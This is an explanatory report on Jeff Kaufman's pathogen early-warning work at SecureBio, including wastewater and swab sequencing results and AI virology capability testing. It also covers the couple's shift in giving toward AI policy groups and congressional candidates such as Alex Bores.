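In 2021, *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* had proposed sequencing nucleic acids from waterways and wastewater around the world and watching for anything growing exponentially. The NAO began in a laboratory at MIT, then became a collaboration between that laboratory and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. The project later moved fully into SecureBio. On 9 March 2026, SecureBio published Kaufman's announcement that it was now called SecureBio Detection.

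Most of the wastewater work is now done through CASPER, a coalition that SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes as a partnership with university laboratories across the United States. The coalition's preprint, *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), covers 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. By November 2025 the network had reached 31 sites in 19 cities, according to SecureBio (2025), and the swab programme was collecting 400 to 800 swabs a week. In 2024 the team had been running swabs in batches of 25 to 30.

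In its March update, SecureBio (2026) counted 1.3 trillion wastewater reads from CASPER in the Sequence Read Archive, a public database, more than half of the archive's metagenomic wastewater data. The team had also collected over 16,000 swabs. By June it was processing more than 50 billion read pairs a week (a pair is two reads from the same fragment) and planned to more than double that within a year. Sequencing on that scale would cost about $2.3 million a year at the 2024 list price.

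Kaufman wanted to cut the processing time from about 12 hours to about 2, and thought that under an hour should be possible. This would shorten the total delay only slightly, because the coalition's fastest result by March had taken seven days from collecting a sample to notifying health officials. SecureBio saw a way to get the total down to five days and, with much more investment, eventually three. The delay matters because an epidemic keeps growing in the meantime. If infections double every week, an outbreak that has reached one person in 1,000 when a sample is collected will have reached one in 500 when officials are notified seven days later.

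### What it has found so far

The wastewater network had detected measles 21 times by March 2026. The first detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people. In November 2025 the network found mumps downstream from an international airport, and the sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States. SecureBio concluded that the virus probably came from someone vaccinated shortly before flying in. A later sample contained wild mumps. The swabs have detected four coronaviruses other than the one that causes covid, and more than a dozen types of rhinovirus, a common cause of colds.

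By December 2024, the search for engineered sequences had flagged three, all derived from HIV. Kaufman explained that one was a common laboratory tool and probably came from contamination. He still counted its detection as a success, since the software is meant to flag such sequences.

These results show that the system can find rare viruses and identify them precisely, but they provide much less evidence about how often it misses them. SecureBio acknowledges that to work out the system's sensitivity to measles, it would have to know how many of its sites had cases that it failed to detect. A single detection in a city of a million people could be due to a sensitive method or a lucky sample.

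Wastewater also contains many other microbes, which can make the viruses hard to detect. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, notes that detection can depend more on how much this background obscures the signal than on whom you sample. Waste from aircraft toilets looks more promising because human viruses made up a much larger share of its sequencing reads in early results, but the team needs more samples to be sure.

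Basic design questions are still open. In *Senior Research Scientist, Modeling & System Design* (2026), a job notice from 25 November, SecureBio seeks someone to work out whether wastewater or swabs are better for early detection, how much each extra site adds, and how deeply to sequence each sample. This is a little surprising more than four years after Kaufman joined, though the team could hardly have answered these questions before it had the data.

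Kaufman wants to take stealth pandemics off the list of global catastrophic risks, so that if someone tried to start one, "we would catch it and they would not succeed". Ideally, this would deter them from trying. But detection only helps if governments believe the alarm and act on it while few people feel ill, and sequencing can't make them do that. It also has to happen in more than one country, as Kaufman says.

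### AI and the missing expert

Kaufman opens his 2026 hiring post by arguing that as AI systems become better substitutes for expert biologists, the risk grows that someone could engineer a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone detects it. Few people have had the necessary expertise, and most of them have no wish to cause harm. If AI can supply the expertise, that protection weakens, and a system that can detect an attack regardless of who is behind it becomes more valuable.

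This is more concrete than the AI disaster stories that seemed silly to him in 2017. It also requires only a person who wants to misuse an AI, not an AI with goals of its own.

SecureBio's other main activity is measuring this risk. With the Center for AI Safety, it built the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks hard questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory work. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that when the test came out in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026, puts OpenAI's newest flagship model at about 61%, both on the original test and on a version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. That is nearly three times the expert score, though only about three points above the previous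 Astra model. The figure excludes questions the model refused to answer and comes from a variant with some safeguards switched off, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than the answers the public could get from it.

In 2025 the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either AI models or the internet alone, and had them attempt practical tasks for eight weeks. Success rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice explained part of this result. The 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about what current models can do, and a new one might find a larger effect. No one has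 run one yet, so the test scores support Kaufman's worry but don't show how large the added risk is. SecureBio has an interest in this question because it raises money for a detection system that the risk makes more urgent, but the trial's result went against that interest and SecureBio's researchers discussed it openly.

SecureBio now has frontier AI models do the first review of flagged reads, because the growing volume of data threatened to produce more than people could check. It gives the models written criteria and a tool for searching known sequences. They handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human reviewers' workload by about 80%.

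## Giving to AI policy and political campaigns, 2022 to 2026

The couple had less to give after Kaufman left Google, and they soon began giving to different causes. GiveWell's funds received 47% of their donations in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. They also stopped funding EA community building, which used to receive half of their donations, and gave nothing to the EA Infrastructure Fund after December 2022. About two-thirds of their donations in 2023 and 2024 went instead to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields and places them in US government offices. In late 2025 the couple began giving to groups that work on AI itself.

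The table sums the entries in Kaufman's ledger, which counts gifts from the first week of January 2026 towards 2025. The table omits $2,100 for One Day Sooner, which represents volunteers in medical trials that deliberately infect people. The couple's official totals exclude the last two columns.

| Year | GiveWell | Horizon | AI policy, journalism and security groups | Political candidates | Pay Kaufman turned down |
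|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $35,000 | $37,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2024 | $16,000 | $64,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2025 | $10,543 | $0 | $131,941 | $29,200 | $61,000 |
| 2026, to 30 March | $0 | $0 | $50,059 | $8,200 | $22,500 |

On Christmas Day 2025 the couple split $42,172 equally between GiveWell and three AI groups: the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the Civic AI Security Program and the Alliance for Secure AI Action. In January 2026 they gave $50,156 each to the Secure AI Project, which works on AI legislation, and the American Security Fund. The American Security Foundation's *Organization Overviews* says the Fund works with elected officials to confront threats to national security and protect America's technological lead. In February they gave $50,059 to the AI Policy Network. Starr's *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying* says the network lobbies Congress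 for data-centre security and transparency rules and gives much of its attention to the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

According to the ledger, the couple made the 2025 gifts because they saw more urgent opportunities and expected other people's donations to grow in the next few years. The ledger doesn't include a reason for choosing these groups over others.

Kaufman had ended his 2017 inquiry undecided about AI, but by June 2025 he counted its risks among the most important problems in the world. In *Conflicted on AI Politics*, Kaufman (2025) worried most that AI could let ordinary people create pandemics, make totalitarian surveillance much easier, and gradually take charge of critical systems without proper safeguards. He was uneasy about his allies, though, because he likes new technology and found many popular complaints about AI, such as its use of water and energy,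 unconvincing. People who made those complaints wanted AI to slow down, as he did, and political movements usually need members with very different values. But he thought the same habit of stressing the downsides had harmed housing and nuclear power. He decided to keep objecting to bad arguments while putting more effort into showing where he agreed.

### What the 81% leaves out

The couple's official total for 2025 is 81% of their adjusted gross income of $176,400:

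*$42,172 + $50,156 + $50,156 = $142,484*

This excludes $14,000 each for two congressional candidates, $1,200 for a candidate for state treasurer in Delaware, and the $61,000 in pay that Kaufman turned down at SecureBio. With those included, the total is much higher:

*$142,484 + $29,200 + $61,000 = $232,684*

If the missing pay counts as income, they gave up about 98% of $237,400. They could do this only by living partly on savings. According to their spending review for the year, they took $72,000 out of ordinary savings and put $51,564 into retirement accounts. The review has no line for political gifts, and its "Other" category, at $12,000, is too small to include them.

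Turning down pay like this, known as salary sacrifice, has a tax advantage over donating it, because payroll tax is due on wages even if the worker gives them all away. In *Passing Up Pay*, Kaufman (2022) gave the example of a couple who earn $300,000 and donate half. They pay $51,000 in taxes, their employers pay another $22,000, and they keep $99,000. Part of this tax is payroll tax, which is normally 7.65% each for employer and employee, so turning down $61,000 saves the two sides about $9,300 in total.

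Kaufman took a voluntary pay cut of $15,000 a year, or 10%, starting in January 2025. He writes in *Voluntary Salary Reduction* that he had assumed he and Wise were drawing down their savings, but found that they were $9,000 richer than when he left Google, even after donating half their income. In August, after Wise's employer stopped offering such cuts, he raised his to 75%. He ended it on 1 March 2026 because he wanted more choice in where to donate. A pay cut can only benefit the employer, and a charity like SecureBio can already draw on foundations and other donors whose money cannot go to a political campaign.

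### Why give sooner?

Kaufman made two arguments for giving away savings now. The first, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025), published on 3 December, was based on expected donations from Anthropic employees. Many of them are sympathetic to effective altruism, and by late 2025 there was talk of the company being worth $300 billion. The median date on a prediction market for its stock market listing was June 2027. Kaufman reasoned that these employees might soon give billions, and that the organisations he most wanted to support would then be limited more by capacity than by money. He had learned from his own project that programmes take time to grow, so he thought early money that prepared them for later funding would be especially valuable.

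Kaufman gave an example in which other people will donate $1 million to a charity this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000 to give. You could split it evenly between the years or give it all now. Either way, you give $100,000 now, and the other $100,000 would increase this year's funding by 9% or next year's by 1%. If each extra dollar does less good as a budget grows, it is better to give it all now. Kaufman wished he had done this with 80,000 Hours, giving more before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

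The example works only if the later donors choose the same charities. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, or that its staff might have to wait a long time to sell shares or might want to fund other things. The argument is strongest for young organisations that could use a year's head start to hire people, and much weaker for charities that buy bednets, which they can do at almost any time.

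The second argument, from *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026), published on 25 May, was that long-term savings would improve the couple's lives only if AI turned out not to matter much. If AI went very badly, the savings would be mostly useless, and if it went very well, the world would be so rich that the couple wouldn't need them. Kaufman thought the chance that AI would not matter much was "getting pretty small".

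He also made forecasts for 2028. He gave a 55% chance that the world would have changed substantially by then, mainly because of AI:

- 10% for futures so bad that he would not be alive to write a follow-up
- 10% for futures so good that nobody would need him to work on biosecurity
- 35% for strange futures in which people survive but things are not clearly good

He warned readers not to put much weight on these numbers. Two years earlier he had estimated about a 10% chance that AI, war or other major events would make everything strange by 2026, and his estimates had not changed the couple's spending much.

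The forecast leaves a 45% chance that the world will not have changed substantially by 2028, which is not small. Both statements can be true if most of the change comes later, and Kaufman, who is about 40, is saving for a retirement decades away. But his own guesses about disaster don't get much worse with time. When a reader objected that 10% was far too high, he estimated off the cuff that his risk of dying in a global catastrophe was 10% by mid-2028, 20% by 2030 and 25% by 2040. So for a normal world to become unlikely, most of the remaining probability would have to move to very good or strange futures, and he gave no later figures for those.

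Kaufman's plan is weakest in the strange futures. In *Conflicted on AI Politics*, he had predicted that people might become economically marginal, as horses did once trucks became cheap and capable. Wages could then collapse while shares kept their value, and savings might matter more than ever. Kaufman saw a version of this problem and considered a bad future short of extinction the largest risk to his plan, but he had trouble seeing how moderately higher savings would make a large difference.

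Being wrong would do this couple only limited financial harm. After paying off their mortgage, they would still have about $1 million saved. Withdrawing 4% a year would bring in about $3,300 a month, and with rental income they would have around $100,000 a year before tax. Their net worth rose 18% after inflation in the year they gave 81%, because the shares in their retirement accounts went up. Kaufman therefore planned to give away the rest of their ordinary savings by 2028 and thought they should stop adding to the retirement accounts. Few households could safely copy this, and one reader wrote that their retirement savings were far smaller and that the post had made them slightly anxious.

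### From Carrick Flynn to Alex Bores

In February 2022, the couple made their first political donation since college, giving $5,800 to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate who had worked on pandemic preparedness. They usually preferred to donate through funds, whose staff have more time to compare options, but campaign finance law doesn't allow this for candidates. Flynn lost his primary and returned $3,219.52. In *Coming Around To Political Donations*, Kaufman (2026) writes that Flynn did not lose for lack of money. His main lesson was to find out early whether a candidate appeals to voters, and he considered an earlier win in a local election very good evidence of that.

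For more than three years he remained open to political gifts but found none compelling enough. In *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?* (Kaufman, 2024), he considered where donors with less money might have an advantage over a large funder like Open Philanthropy. In autumn 2025 he met Eric Neyman, who was forming a working group to rank political donations by how much they would improve the long-term future.

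Neyman recommended Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Kaufman read Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, talked to friends and spoke briefly with Bores. Bores had already won an election, so he met the standard Kaufman had adopted after Flynn's defeat. The couple gave him $14,000 on 20 October, the day Neyman published the analysis on his blog. Two days later they gave the same amount to Scott Wiener, a California state senator who had written that state's AI safety law. In March 2026 they gave $7,000 to Manny Rutinel, a congressional candidate in Colorado, and another $1,200 to Michael Smith, the candidate for Delaware treasurer.

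### Money that charities cannot use

By June 2026, Kaufman thought that political donations should become his main way of giving. Neither charities nor donor-advised funds, which hold money already committed to charity, can fund candidates. He expected much of the coming money from Anthropic employees to be in these funds. A billionaire giving personal money to a candidate has the same legal limit as a programmer. These restrictions make a modest donor with uncommitted money unusually useful.

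For 2025 and 2026, federal law lets a person give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, counting the primary and general separately, so a couple can give $14,000. Bores and Wiener each received that amount. Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* shows senior Google figures such as Kent Walker and Jeff Dean giving candidates $3,500 at a time.

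But the limit applies only to gifts to the campaign. Super PACs, political committees that spend independently of the candidate, can accept unlimited sums. So Kaufman's argument works only if a dollar given to the campaign is worth much more than a dollar spent by an outside group. That is plausible because campaigns can pay their own staff, choose their own message and buy television time at lower rates close to an election. However, the limit applies to each donor separately, so if a thousand Anthropic employees each gave one candidate the maximum from their own money, the candidate would receive $7 million.

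Anthropic's wealth is a reason to give early to charities that its employees will later fund. It is a much weaker reason to give early to candidates, because they can't receive money from donor-advised funds. The better reason to give early to candidates is that elections have fixed dates and laws on AI may come soon.

By the end of March, the couple had given about $182,000 to AI groups and $37,400 to candidates since the change of direction. To make candidates the main recipients and still give away $140,000 a year, they would have to find ten congressional candidates who each deserved the full $14,000 that federal limits allowed the couple to give.

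### The New York primary

Outside groups made Bores's campaign one of the country's most expensive tests of AI politics. In November 2025, a few weeks after the couple's gift, the AI industry's new super PAC, Leading the Future, chose him as its first target, Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. The super PAC's backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A week before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that it had spent $7.6 million against Bores, while groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him.

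Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported a margin of 39% to 35% with 85% of the votes counted. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that final spending against Bores was roughly $8 million and that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million on Lasher.

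One defeat is weak evidence of whether the gift was a good bet. Bores had a 42% chance on a prediction market in early June, and a commenter on Kaufman's post pointed out that this favored donating, because money matters most in a close race. The test from 2022 didn't help here, because Lasher had also won a seat in the state legislature. The gift may also have cost less than it seems. A candidate who loses a primary normally has to return money given for the general election, so if the couple gave up to the limit for both elections, they should get $7,000 back.

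It is harder to estimate how much a Bores win would have changed. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against reading the result as a simple victory for the industry's money, and Lasher did not oppose AI regulation. The main benefit of electing Bores would have been having a member of Congress who understood AI and would lead on it, which is harder to value than one more vote.

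By late June, AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly $28 million came from groups that favour safety rules and $22 million from their opponents. Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return. A few days later, Axios (2026) reported that Public First Action, the largest of the pro-safety groups, said it had raised $80 million. With that much money available for outside spending, Kaufman's case for direct gifts increasingly depends on their doing something that super PACs can't.

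On 25 June a reader commented on Kaufman's post to ask whether the result had changed anyone's mind. By 5 July, Kaufman had not published another post on donations. In Thing of Things' *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* (2026), Ozy Brennan, whose arguments Kaufman had cited, still recommended that Americans give directly to political candidates.

### Can donors check the advice?

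Ian Turner, another commenter, agreed that small donors might have a large effect on elections but doubted that they could know whom to support. Kaufman replied that he follows the recommendations of Neyman's group. He said that evaluating candidates is hard, but so is evaluating charities or deciding whether he should stay at SecureBio, and that people make progress on each of these questions by giving it their full attention.

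Turner answered that he had meant the difficulty of choosing an evaluator. He trusts GiveWell because it publishes its reasoning, and he had checked parts of it himself. Political campaigns have opponents, so a good adviser has to keep some of the most important information private, and an adviser with many followers would become a target for political operatives. This is a better objection than the one Kaufman answered, because full attention from experts doesn't help a donor who can't tell which experts are good. Neyman did publish his analysis of Bores, which gives donors something to check. But his form for people who want recommendations asks for a phone number and a professional reference, and a reader on another forum asked why.

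Kaufman's post begins with Rachel Shu's 2021 essay on small donors and elections, which had first made the idea seem plausible to him. Shu then gave an example of the problem when she disclosed that she had written the essay as part of a coordinated political strategy, to prepare readers for a later appeal on behalf of a candidate like Flynn. Her readers in 2021 would have wanted to know this, though it doesn't make her argument wrong.

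Another commenter objected that people have often believed the best thing they could do for the world was put their own group in power. The commenter thought it was much more unusual to help the poorest while asking for nothing in return. Kaufman replied that history is some evidence, but donors can learn from it and circumstances change. He also said that he gives to people in both parties who he thinks would reduce the risks from AI and biology, so "my Group" is a poor description of them. He added that attempts to help the poor have sometimes gone badly too.

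The second reply is only partly convincing. Kaufman himself says the recipients have mostly been Democrats, and Bores, Wiener and Rutinel all are. The group in the objection could also be people of any party who share his view of AI. The more practical danger is that if concern about AI becomes associated with one party, the other may turn against it, making it harder to pass laws that need votes from both. Kaufman can reduce this risk by supporting more Republicans, if he can find ones he trusts on AI.

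Political gifts are also public record. A commenter on Neyman's post admitted to looking up other people's donations, and some government employers may do the same. This makes little difference to Kaufman, who publishes his gifts anyway, but it could matter to a younger donor who hopes to work in government.

Kaufman has mixed feelings about the change. He is glad to be using his position as an independent donor, which he had wanted to do for years. But the change, like his earlier move to catastrophic risk, takes him further from helping the world's poorest people, who he says "would very clearly benefit a lot from my money". He made both changes because he thought his money or work would do more good that way.
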